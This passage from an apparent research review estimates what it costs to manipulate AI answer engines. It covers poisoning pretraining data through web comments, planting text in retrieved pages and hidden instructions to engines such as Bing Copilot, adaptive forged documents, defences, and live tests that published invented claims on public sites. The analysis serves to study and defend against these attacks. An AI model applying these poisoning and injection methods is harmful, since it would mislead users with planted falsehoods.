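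For q = 4, these exponents are 2/3 and 3/2. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the damage 100-fold with the first exponent and about 32,000-fold with the second. In the real training runs too, the fitted exponent changed with model size and training time. Extrapolating damage measured in a small model to a large one could therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude.

These findings are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, who measured a narrow response to one phrase, while Halder and colleagues measured general quality after much heavier corruption. A false museum charge falls between these cases because it is as narrow as a backdoor, but the rest of the training text may contain evidence against it.

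### Getting comments into a training set

Even a reliable estimate of the number of documents needed would count only the text that reaches the model. Anthropic argues that getting text into the training data is the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often an outsider's text gets through in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They looked beyond Wikipedia because it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset. Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3.

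Graf and colleagues studied public comments, which outsiders can leave on a great many sites. They divided a comment's route into three stages.

The first is finding a page with comments. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training data, and detected comments on 3.4%. The second is extraction, in which software keeps the main text and removes menus and other clutter. The researchers replaced existing comments in their copies of the pages with planted questions and answers, and 71.9% of these survived. The third is filtering. Rules about length, repetition and so on passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters passed 5.5% of the pages that reached them.

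The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is the product of the three stages:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Genuine comments passed the filters only slightly more often than the planted ones, at 7.2%, so the filters weren't specifically removing false claims. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but the pass rate didn't improve significantly.

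Advertisements can put text on other people's pages, but they fail at the second stage. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, because a browser normally loads an advertisement after the page itself. The price of advertising space therefore doesn't measure the cost of a working attack.

### How many posts 250 documents would take

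Graf and colleagues present the requirement as the number of pages on which the attacker attempts to inject text. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker who needs 250 documents must try about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would cost almost nothing, because a program can detect and skip pages without a comment form. The attacker writes comments only on the 3.4% of pages that have one. The chance that a posted comment survives is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so the attacker needs about 250 / 0.04, or roughly 6,300 comments.

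Both numbers describe the same attack. The larger is the number of pages inspected, and the smaller is the number of comments posted. The comments matter far more to the cost, because each may need an account and some labour, while software can inspect pages by the thousand.

Account requirements make the attack more expensive. Graf and colleagues counted any page with comments as open to planted text, but many sites require an account to comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) accepted them without one. An attacker without accounts could still post 6,300 comments, but would have to inspect about 820,000 pages to find enough places for them, assuming that comments on these pages survive as often as those on other pages.

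The estimate of 6,300 posts also assumes that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents, which nobody has tested. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, matching the 420,000 tokens in 250 documents would take 8,400 surviving comments and about 210,000 posts. The estimate could therefore be too low by a factor of more than 30.

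A developer may also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. This removes fluent false claims much less often than the kind of gibberish used in the best-known experiment. When Graf and colleagues tried it on pages that had passed all the filters, the gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. With rewriting, an attacker would need more than 500,000 posts instead of 6,300 to plant a gibberish backdoor, but only about 50% more posts to plant a plain false claim.

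All these figures assume that every comment appears and is still there when the crawler visits. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, to avoid harming anyone, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. The estimate also starts from pages already in the archive, and an attacker can't be sure which pages the next crawl will collect.

### Posts needed to shift a preference

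Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted claims, and those results can be converted into a cost for something closer to a changed answer. They used three pairs of companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they planted 40 short exchanges that favoured one company, then tested the model on 20 new ones. The score is how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model without a preference should score about 50%.

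The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted exchanges made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of those tokens. The largest model scored 52.5% without them, 63.7% at 0.001% and 71.2% at 0.01%. Raising the share to 0.1% added almost nothing to the score.

Then they trained the models on ordinary example conversations, and most of the effect disappeared in the larger ones. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest less than 15%. After this instruction tuning, the largest model scored 53.6%, 54.6% and 54.0% at the three rates, against 51.3% for the clean model. With so few test questions and no steady rise with the rate, it is hard to say whether anything beyond noise remained.

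The table converts some of these runs into numbers of posted comments. The conversion is this reference's own calculation, not Graf and colleagues'. The number of comments that must survive is the number of training tokens (40 per parameter) times the poisoned share, divided by 50 tokens per comment. Dividing that by the 4% chance that a posted comment survives gives the number that must be posted. The last two columns give the change in the score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

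| Model size | Poisoned share | Planted tokens | Comments posted | Change before tuning | Change after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 130,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 140,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 1.3 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 260,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
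| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 2.6 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 26 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

For the largest model, the smallest dose tested corresponds to about 260,000 comments, about 40 times the number for the gibberish backdoor. A smaller dose might also have worked. The calculation assumes about four tokens to every three English words, that nobody deletes the comments, and that the planted exchanges pass the filters as often as the comments in the survival test. The last assumption is generous to the attacker, since the exchanges in these runs carried "User" and "Assistant" labels that a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also trained models on exchanges without labels, at the highest rate. These exchanges shifted the largest model's score by 18.2 points before tuning, but after tuning the score did not move in the intended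 direction.

In the first four rows, similar amounts of planted text moved the smallest model and the 709-million-parameter model by similar amounts before tuning, although the larger one trained on 11 times as much text. So the constant-number finding may extend beyond backdoors, at least approximately. It doesn't hold everywhere in the data, since 600,000 planted tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved the largest by only 11. Also, whether Boeing is better than Airbus has no settled answer, which may make a model's answer to that question easier to change than its answer about the museum's free entry.

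The pattern does not hold after tuning. With nearly the same amount of planted text, a shift of 5.5 points remained in the smaller model and only 1.5 in the larger one. We can therefore infer little about the assistants people use from a document count that is constant across raw models.

The conversion also depends on what counts as success. At a threshold of 50%, the cost would be zero, because even the clean models scored slightly above that. At 60%, the smallest dose would be enough for the largest model before tuning, but no tested dose would be enough afterwards. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of prepared sentences and did not ask the models to write their own, so neither threshold measures the answers a user would read.

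### What nobody has measured in current models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while developers of frontier models train on trillions. Assuming the dose behind the 260,000 comments is the right one to extrapolate, an attack on a training set of 10 trillion tokens would still require 260,000 comments if the number of planted tokens needed stays constant. It would require about 50 million if the share needed stays constant. No published experiment shows which estimate is closer for a changed answer, or whether either amount would have any effect after tuning.

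Studies disagree on whether planted beliefs survive later tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that they persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while Graf and colleagues found that little remained at 1.3 billion. Zhang's group planted about twice as much text as the highest dose Graf's group used for its largest model, and the two groups used different conversations for the later training. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Commercial developers add further stages, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. They also use their own filters, which may be stricter or looser than the open ones Graf's group tested.

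Even if an answer engine's model had learned the false $12 price, the engine might search for the museum's own page and give the correct one. How often this would happen is also unknown, and the cost of manipulation depends on it because the success threshold applies to the answers that visitors receive.

Only developers could fill most of these gaps, because outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model and shouldn't spread falsehoods across the web in the hope that a developer will collect them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to large training runs at several doses and check which ones remain at the end. Developers could extend the method to ordinary answers by adding statements about an invented museum and comparing the finished model's replies at each dose, with search switched on and off.

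## Laboratory tests of text planted in retrieved pages

Researchers can study retrieval manipulation without training a model or publishing anything false. They run an answer engine themselves, add planted text to the pages its search returns, and compare the answers with and without it. To test how readily an engine would repeat the false $12 charge at the Westhaven museum, they could add a sentence to a retrieved forum page before it reaches the engine, and the public would never see it. But this setup skips some of the work an attacker would have to do, so most laboratory results cover only part of the cost.

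### What a laboratory test isolates

The simplest tests skip the search. Researchers choose a list of pages, alter one and give the whole list to the model. According to *SAGEO Arena* (2026), most tests of GEO work this way, and so assume that an edited page would still reach the model.

Other tests keep the search but control what it returns. SafeSearch, a set of 300 test cases described in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), adds one unreliable website to real search results. Every agent sees the same evidence, so any difference in the answers comes from how the agents handle it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) holds the question, the clean pages and the number of planted pages constant and varies only how elaborately the planted pages imitate credible ones. It also logs which planted text each agent received, since an agent may not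 retrieve all of it.

That log matters because a planted page has to pass two hurdles. Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell Tech group that tested deep-research agents, never saw a report name their invented product unless the agent had received the planted text. In that case,

Pr[adoption] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[adoption given exposure].

A test that hands the planted text to the model sets the first factor, the chance of retrieval, to 1 and measures only the second, the chance that the engine repeats the text. Suppose the engine repeats the false museum charge in 60% of such tests. If the threshold for success is 50%, one post appears to be enough. But if the engine retrieves that page for only 30% of visitors, just 18% of them get the false answer. Even a perfectly persuasive post would reach only 30%, so the attacker has to alter more pages or make this one rank higher. Zhang and colleagues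 cite an estimate that companies already spend more than $80 billion a year on conventional search engine optimization. A test that assumes retrieval leaves out the expense of achieving it and so understates the cost of the attack.

The two factors also have to be measured on the same questions, because planted text may most easily change an engine's answers to questions for which the engine never retrieves a page that outsiders can edit.

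### Early tests on document collections and product lists

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five short texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The system then gave their chosen false answer to 97 of 100 questions. Without the attack, it answered 70 correctly.

The experiment planted five texts in a collection of 2.7 million, but the model received only the five passages that best matched the question, and about 96% of those were planted. This shows that a model will accept false text when it receives almost nothing else, but provides little evidence about how it handles one false page among several accurate ones.

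The attacker in this experiment could not see the collection or query the target model, but could add texts freely and knew each question word for word. When Zou and colleagues planted the false statements without using the question's wording, the planted share of the retrieved passages fell to 48% and the success rate to 69%. On a collection of web pages, success fell from 91% to 57%. They also planted copies of the bare question, which the system always retrieved but which produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Writing a set of five texts took only about eight calls to GPT-4. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported higher success than earlier methods.

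Two other groups studied recommendations. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put 50 pages about invented products on their own website, some with hidden instructions to the model. When Bing Copilot chose between invented and real cameras, it recommended the invented ones 34.0% of the time without the instructions and 59.4% with them, about as often as Nikon's or Fujifilm's (57.9%). But the researchers told Bing in their questions to look on their website, because the pages would not have ranked in an ordinary search. They succeeded once without naming a site, by hiding text on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly for the laboratory's name.

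Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, also assumed that the engine had already selected the attacker's page. They gave models the pages of eight competing products and added text to the page of the product that usually came last, to try to promote it. An automated search improved this text, using the model's rankings as feedback. Across 50 product categories, the promoted product rose by an average of 5.0 places with GPT-4 Turbo and 3.4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It rose by 2.9 places with an online model from Perplexity, which received the addresses of the altered pages and so didn't have to find them.

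Gains like these are hard to compare across papers because scoring methods differ. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 manipulation methods on 729 items, always editing one description in a list the model already had. Each method was scored from 0 (no movement) to 1 (from last place to first). The same texts from one method averaged 0.25 under its developers' scoring program and 0.05 under the shared one, which used a different prompt and took the median over ten orderings of the list.

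The strongest method in this comparison relied on feedback, like Pfrommer's, and scored 0.18, while a single attempt without feedback scored 0.05. The strongest method called the ranking model an average of 74 times per item, twice for each version of the text, so it tested about 37 versions. That takes minutes in a laboratory, but on the web each trial has to wait until the engine fetches the revised page again. At one trial a day, 37 trials would take more than five weeks.

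### Thirteen words in a search result

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent would retrieve the altered page, rather than assuming it would. They ran their 176 questions, in 11 topic groups, through STORM, Co-STORM and a third open-source research agent, OmniThink. Each agent turns a question into several searches, which in this test returned real Google results. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the reports.

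Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where the public writes the content. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. An attacker who finds such a page doesn't need to predict a visitor's exact words or the agent's searches.

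For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often. Whenever the agent retrieved that page again, their software added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the page's roughly 25-word search excerpt. They repeated the test with the three most frequently retrieved pages, and then with every retrieved page from one forum. The table gives percentages of runs, and a run counts as adoption if the report named the invented product or business.

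| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure | Adoption given exposure | Adoption in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1 | 61.9 | 40.9 |
| Co-STORM | Whole forum | 66.7 | 61.0 | 40.7 |
| STORM | One | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| STORM | Three | 87.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| STORM | Whole forum | 90.3 | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |
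| OmniThink | Three | 78.7 | 41.7 | 32.8 |
| OmniThink | Whole forum | 86.4 | 23.1 | 20.0 |

With a threshold of 50%, a tester who assumed exposure would conclude that altering one page is enough for Co-STORM and altering three is enough for STORM. Over all runs, none of the tested alterations reached 50% for Co-STORM, and only altering a whole forum reached it for STORM.

Even these lower rates overstate what an outsider could achieve, for two reasons. The researchers chose each page from records of the agent's searches on the same questions, whereas an outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches. Their software also guaranteed that the planted words appeared in the excerpt. On the live web, the search engine chooses the excerpt, and it may not include a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. If the comment appeared one time in five, Co-STORM's 30.7% would fall to about 6%.

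Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that read whole pages, so these results don't depend on the excerpt. They added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, the least favourable position for an attacker. With three threads altered, adoption given exposure was 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. These rates are 9 to 12 points lower than in the excerpt test that altered three pages. Zhang and colleagues call the Co-STORM rate comparable to the excerpt result, but they compare it with the test that altered one page. Over all runs, adoption was between 18% and 31%.

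After Reddit moderators reported real attempts to influence AI answers about supplements, the group ran 460 questions on that subject through Co-STORM. When Co-STORM was exposed to the planted text, its report included the invented compound 46.5% of the time, close to the earlier figure. But the questions were more varied, so it was exposed on only 21.5% of them, and the compound appeared in 10% of all reports.

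### What the 38–51% refers to

Zhang and colleagues describe their best-known figure, 38–51%, in two ways. In the abstract, it is the share of reports that cited the planted content, which agents retrieved in 57–76% of runs. In the introduction, it is the share of reports that mentioned the invented name when the agent had received the planted text. Their results match the introduction. Across all runs with one altered page, reports mentioned the name 22–37% of the time and cited the page 34–61% of the time.

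The abstract has a similar problem with a second range, 30–53%. It describes this as the citation rate after an attack on an entire subreddit, but in the results it is the rate of mentions given exposure when the researchers altered three full threads.

The overall rates don't seem to cover all 176 questions. STORM's 37.1% can't be a share of 176 runs, since 65 mentions would be 36.9% and 66 would be 37.5%. Its published percentages fit 53 mentions in 143 runs. The 33 missing runs equal the number of questions about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, for which STORM found almost no recurring user-written pages to target. If those questions count as failures, the adoption rate falls to 30%. Leaving them out is reasonable for an attacker who can choose the topic, but not for a developer who wants the average risk across topics.

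### Defences and what they cost in quality

The simplest defence is to ignore user-written sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them for Co-STORM. It then retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and did not search for replacements. A grading model's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how varied the sources were fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

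The researchers conclude that blocking degrades the reports, but the losses they measured are small. They argue that the scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and miss what first-hand accounts contribute. This is plausible, particularly for questions like how to cancel a broadband contract, but confirming it would require human readers or a check of whether the advice works. An attacker can also still use forums that are not on the blocklist.

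A developer could instead have a language model check each retrieved text. Checking only user-written pages would increase model calls by 7–11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much planted text such a check would catch. Nimase and colleagues measured this for product descriptions, using a checker set to flag 6% of unaltered descriptions. It caught 60% of the edits by their strongest method when one model wrote them, but only 22% when another model did.

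Filters that look for unnatural text did worse. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, or how improbable a text's wording is, and found that excerpts with planted text were slightly more predictable than ordinary comments. A filter that removes improbable text would therefore discard ordinary comments first.

The researchers also tried to spot manipulation in the finished reports. The manipulated reports resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. This was a weak test because the clean reports answered different questions. A fairer baseline would compare two clean reports on the same question.

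### Planted documents that adapt to defences

Attackers can rewrite planted text that stops working. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with search agents built on five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1. The agents searched a fixed collection of 197 million web pages to answer questions that required facts from several documents. For each question, a language model wrote a forged document, and software placed it among the search results. Between rounds, another model compared successful forgeries with failed ones and revised the writing strategies. The agents received warnings that described either the previous round's strategies or the current ones.

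An attack succeeded if the agent accepted the forgery as evidence or refused to answer because the sources conflicted. Over three rounds, the evolving attack succeeded in 64–75% of cases when the warnings lagged behind and 60–65% when they were current. AuthChain, an older method that doesn't adapt, succeeded in 56% and 38% of cases, respectively.

However, the evolving attack succeeded mostly by making agents refuse to answer. In the first round, before the agents had any warning, they accepted its forgeries in 27% of cases on average and refused to answer in 48%. They accepted forgeries from AuthChain, the older method, in 51%. AuthChain would therefore have worked better for someone who wanted an engine to state a particular falsehood.

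The choice between these outcomes also changes which attack needs the fewest tokens per success. Wang and colleagues counted the tokens needed to write each forged document for Qwen3-Max on one set of 100 questions. The table shows those counts divided by the success rates for unwarned agents. FactSwap is a simple method that replaces key facts in a genuine document.

| Method | Tokens per document | Accepted | Refused to answer | Tokens per acceptance | Tokens per acceptance or refusal |
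|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSwap | 874 | 8% | 12% | 10,900 | 4,400 |
| AuthChain | 1,841 | 47% | 4% | 3,900 | 3,600 |
| Evolving attack, first round | 2,690 | 20% | 59% | 13,500 | 3,400 |

If only acceptance counts, the evolving attack costs more than three times as much as AuthChain. If refusals count too, it is slightly cheaper.

The token counts exclude the work of developing the strategies. The full experiment for this model and question set used 94 million tokens, and all 15 combinations of model and question set used 1.48 billion. Those totals include the defence and the judging, which an attacker could partly avoid. An attacker can also reuse a strategy once it exists. The experiment also made the attacker's job easier by supplying the question and its correct answer. The ranking software scored the forgery with the question placed in front of it, a boost the genuine pages did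 not get.

Warnings helped some models far more than others. On the same question set, GLM-5.1 gave correct answers unaffected by the forgery 30% of the time without a warning and 82% with a current one, while Qwen-Turbo improved only from 28% to 36%. When the researchers kept the warning fixed and let the attack evolve, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 25% in the first round to 15% in the third. An estimate of the cost of manipulation based on one fixed set of attacks can therefore become too high within a few rounds.

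### Several competitors at once

Most of these tests have one attacker, but several sellers may want the same recommendation. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) cites work by Puerto and others in which the gains from rewriting pages shrank when several documents used the same strategies. The paper's own method, which accounts for competing pages when rewriting a page, outperformed 15 single strategies.

Nestaas and colleagues found a more harmful effect with hidden instructions. They tested Bing and Perplexity on four competing products and varied how many of the product pages contained the instructions. A seller did better by adding them, whatever the other sellers did, but as more pages included them, the engines recommended every product less often than when no page did. Claude 3 Opus, running through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything.

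So a price measured with one attacker is probably too low for a product whose rivals are also planting text, and it can change when a rival starts or stops. A report on recommendations should state how many competitors were manipulating their pages during the test. This matters less for the museum's admission charge, where the planted text competes mainly with accurate pages.

### Checking a laboratory result

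The table compares the main assumptions behind these experiments.

| Study | Write access | Retrieval | Knowledge of the question | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Assumed | Tested in a fixed collection | Exact wording | PaLM 2, GPT-4 and others |
| Nestaas and colleagues | Own website | Mostly assumed | Researchers wrote the questions | Bing Copilot and Perplexity in 2024 |
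| Pfrommer and colleagues | Own product page | Assumed | Product category | GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and others |
| Zhang and colleagues | Assumed | Page tested, excerpt assumed | Topic and most wordings | GPT-4o-mini |
| Wang and colleagues | Assumed | Tested with help | Exact wording and correct answer | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.1 and others |
| Nimase and colleagues | Own description | Assumed | Product category | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini and others |

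A reader should first check whether the researchers assumed write access to the page. A seller can edit its own product page for almost nothing, so the assumption barely affects the cost estimate in that case. A stranger posting on someone else's site may have to pass identity checks, meet a minimum account age and get past moderators who delete posts. The total should include the cost of overcoming these barriers.

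If the model was given the page, the result is only the second factor in the product, and converting it to a cost requires an exposure rate from the same questions. If the attacker knew the questions in advance, the result applies to visitors who use that wording. The drop from 97% to 69% in Zou and colleagues' test gives some idea of how much the exact wording can matter.

The age of the model also matters, but its effect is hard to predict. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and public answer engines now use much stronger models. A stronger model may be better at detecting when a single comment contradicts several better sources. But it may also draw more fully on its sources, including text an attacker planted. In Pfrommer and colleagues' tests, the newer GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Testers can't reliably adjust an old model's results to fit a current one, so they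 have to repeat the measurement.

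## Live tests on public answer engines

In a live test, researchers publish text on the open web and then question commercial engines about it. Unlike in many laboratory tests, they can't assume the engine will retrieve the text. It first has to get past a site's moderators, into the engine's index and up its ranking, so the test covers most of the steps an attacker would have to pay for. But the researchers can't see what happens inside the engine, and members of the public may read the planted text.

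### How a live test works

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in China ran the most detailed live test, on ten engines, in spring 2026. They first chose subjects that nobody would act on. The main one was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an imaginary engineering method for fuel tanks in microgravity.

Next, the researchers checked that the web had no information about the invented subject by questioning the engines and running ordinary web searches. Two researchers separately judged whether any reply contained a specific fact about the subject, and they counted any reply they couldn't agree on as prior coverage. This check can't work for a real subject, such as whether AI will replace junior programmers, because people have already written a great deal about it. For real subjects, the researchers checked only that their markers were absent.

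The markers in the protocol articles included the name of a non-existent institute and a claimed 94.7% reduction in bubble formation. If an engine had no information about the protocol before publication and later gives that figure, it almost certainly got it from the articles. Good markers are hard to devise. The marker list for the programmer question includes the phrase "junior developers", which could appear in any answer on the subject, so the researchers had to judge whether each match came from their text. In a later round, they gave an invented theme park and an invented photography project the same two figures, so they couldn't tell from those figures alone which article an engine had used.

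After publishing, they put the same questions to every engine at the same time each day, with memory features off where possible. Each topic had five questions, ranging from general ones to requests for a decision. One round would not have been enough because answers vary so much. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test by the marketing agency Fractl in which roughly half of the recommended brands changed when Fractl asked the same question twice.

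The Fudan group counted answers that linked to one of its articles separately from answers that contained a marker. The marker count only approximates adoption, because the researchers didn't record whether the engine presented the claim as true.

### Results of the first week

Before planting any text, Liu and colleagues asked each engine 120 ordinary questions to see which sites it cited, and recorded 17,211 citations of 6,356 sites. Citations were more concentrated for some engines than others. Wenxin, Baidu's engine, drew 70.8% of its citations from its top 20 sites, while DeepSeek drew 20.5%. On average, any two engines had only about a third of their top 20 sites in common. For each engine, the researchers picked the most-cited site on which they could publish. This gave nine sites, because some engines had the same one. The researchers published three articles on each site, one per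 topic, for a total of 27.

Over the next seven days they collected 1,004 answers. Of these, 176 (17.5%) cited a planted article and 75 (7.5%) contained a marker.

These averages include the days before an engine had found the articles, and engines that never cited them. The researchers therefore also calculated rates "after first citation", which start on the day an engine first cites an article on the topic and exclude engines that never do. The table gives both rates. The whole-week figures are this reference's estimates, which assume that the 1,004 answers were divided evenly among the topics.

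| Topic | Engines that cited an article | Cited, after first citation | Marker, after first citation | Cited, whole week | Marker, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept (the protocol) | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | about 39% | about 20% |
| Opinion (junior programmers) | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | about 5% | about 1% |
| Invented product (a keyboard) | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | about 9% | about 1% |

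The published comparison uses the rates after first citation, which understates how much the topics differed. For the opinion and the product, those rates exclude the seven engines that ignored the articles. Over the whole week, the protocol's markers appeared about 20 times as often as those for either the opinion or the product. An attacker who wants to know what share of users will see the false answer needs the whole-week rate.

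Engines also differed in how much they took from the pages they cited. Perplexity cited the protocol articles in 13 of 35 answers and never repeated a marker. Doubao cited them in 30 of 35 and repeated a marker in 23. Counting only citations would have put Perplexity's exposure to this kind of manipulation at 37%, even though none of its answers contained anything traceable to the articles.

### Why the invented concept had the highest rates

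Prior coverage could explain only some of these results. The planted articles are all an engine can find about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, whereas a question about programmers' jobs brings up thousands of other pages. That fits the low rates for the opinion topic, but it doesn't explain the result for the keyboard, which was just as fictitious as the protocol.

The keyboard did face another kind of competition, from the many real keyboards that exist. The questions about the protocol also covered different ground, namely what it was, how people used it and how it compared with alternatives, while those about the keyboard led up to whether to buy it. An engine asked to define something has to take its facts from whatever page it finds, but an engine asked for a purchase decision can compare several products without quoting the wrist-pressure figure that served as a marker.

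At least three things changed together between topics: the subject, the amount of competing text and the information requested. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate one cause. The mix of engines also changed, since different engines dropped out for different topics, but this can't fully explain the results. Doubao answered 35 questions about the protocol and 35 about the keyboard, and the number of its answers containing a marker fell from 23 to one. By contrast, Qwen, Alibaba's engine, never cited the protocol articles but cited the keyboard ones in 20 of 35 answers, although only one of those 35 contained a marker.

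The researchers also tested only one topic of each type. They give a 95% confidence interval of 56–69% for the protocol's citation rate, but they treat the 205 answers as independent when these came from eight engines answering the same five questions about one subject. The interval is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a different invented concept.

### Ten more invented topics

The group then ran a second test with ten new made-up topics, including a snack shop, a toy, a television show and a bookstore. Each topic had one article on each of the three sites that had worked best in the first test. The researchers asked all ten engines three questions about each topic every day for a week, which gave 2,100 answers. Of these, 32.4% cited an article and 28.8% contained a marker.

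Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the engines apparently misread. The 95% interval for the success rate is 60% to 98%.

"Success" here means at least one citation or marker in 210 answers, which is far weaker than the thresholds one would use for a cost figure. If success means a marker in at least half of all answers across the ten engines, only the photography project passes, at 56.2%. The snack shop reaches 47.6% and the smart-home device 16.7%.

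Markers appeared in 45 of the 100 combinations of engine and topic. In those 45 combinations, 604 of 945 answers (64%) contained a marker. For each of the nine successful topics, the engines that repeated a marker at all did so in more than half of their answers on average. An engine therefore tended either never to repeat an invention or to repeat it most of the time. For an attacker who cared about only one engine and set a threshold of 50%, three posts would often have been enough, at least for people who already knew the invention's name and asked about it.

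The toy and the smart-home device in the second test were also invented products, yet markers appeared in 17–18% of all answers about them, compared with about 1% for the keyboard. Being a product therefore can't by itself explain the keyboard's low rate. The crowded market for keyboards, the wording of the questions or the choice of sites may matter more.

DeepSeek cited nothing that the researchers planted in either test. Its ordinary citations were also the most widely spread of any engine's. This may have protected it, but one engine is too little evidence to be sure.

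### Choosing a site or adding more posts

To find out how much the site matters, Liu and colleagues wrote a pair of articles about each of five little-known travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but took opposite views. They published one on a site that the engines often cited and the other on a site that the engines rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first.

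The researchers then kept adding posts to each less favoured site until one was cited. The best site needed 20 posts. The worst, a WordPress site they hosted themselves, had no citations within a week even with 40 posts.

The researchers looked only for the first sign of a post in any engine's answers, so the results don't show that one well-placed article is worth 20 badly placed ones. What happens afterwards may differ a great deal. They also added the extra posts after the first round, which gave the earlier posts more time to enter an index, so some of the apparent effect of posting more may have come from waiting. Still, the two sites came out in the same order all five times, and a cost estimate based on a badly chosen site could easily be 20 times too high.

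Adding posts to a good site also increased citations, but less than proportionally. The group invented six pieces of military equipment and published 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 articles about each on Sohu, a large Chinese portal. The ten engines cited these articles 24, 61, 65, 80, 98 and 128 times, respectively. Twenty articles brought 5.3 times as many citations as one.

Even this may overstate the benefit to an attacker. The researchers counted every cited link, and one answer can link to several articles. With 20 articles available, an engine might cite three in an answer instead of one, which raises the count without changing any more answers. The researchers also used a different invention for each number of articles and published each set at a different time, so the chip with 20 articles may have been easier to find than the backpack with one for reasons other than the number of articles.

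For some engines, extra posts made no difference. ChatGPT and Qwen never cited the Sohu articles, and Google's engine cited them only when the number of posts was lowest. ChatGPT did cite the protocol articles in the first test, when the researchers had also published on sites it preferred. The cost of using Sohu to manipulate ChatGPT therefore appeared to be infinite, but the cost of using another site was finite.

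### What remained after deletion

The researchers deleted the first test's articles after 11 days. The opinion articles disappeared from the answers by the next day, but Doubao kept citing the protocol articles for the remaining four days of questioning. Qwen had cited the keyboard articles before the deletion, but afterwards Yuanbao and Doubao cited them instead. This probably happened because engines keep stored copies of pages and refresh them at different times.

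A post may keep working for some days after a moderator removes it, so the attacker can put off the cost of replacing it. Defenders can't end a false answer just by getting the page taken down. Four days is too short to show how long the effect lasts. The posts had also been online for 11 days before the researchers removed them, while a post that a moderator deletes within an hour may never enter an index.

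### The $14 purchase

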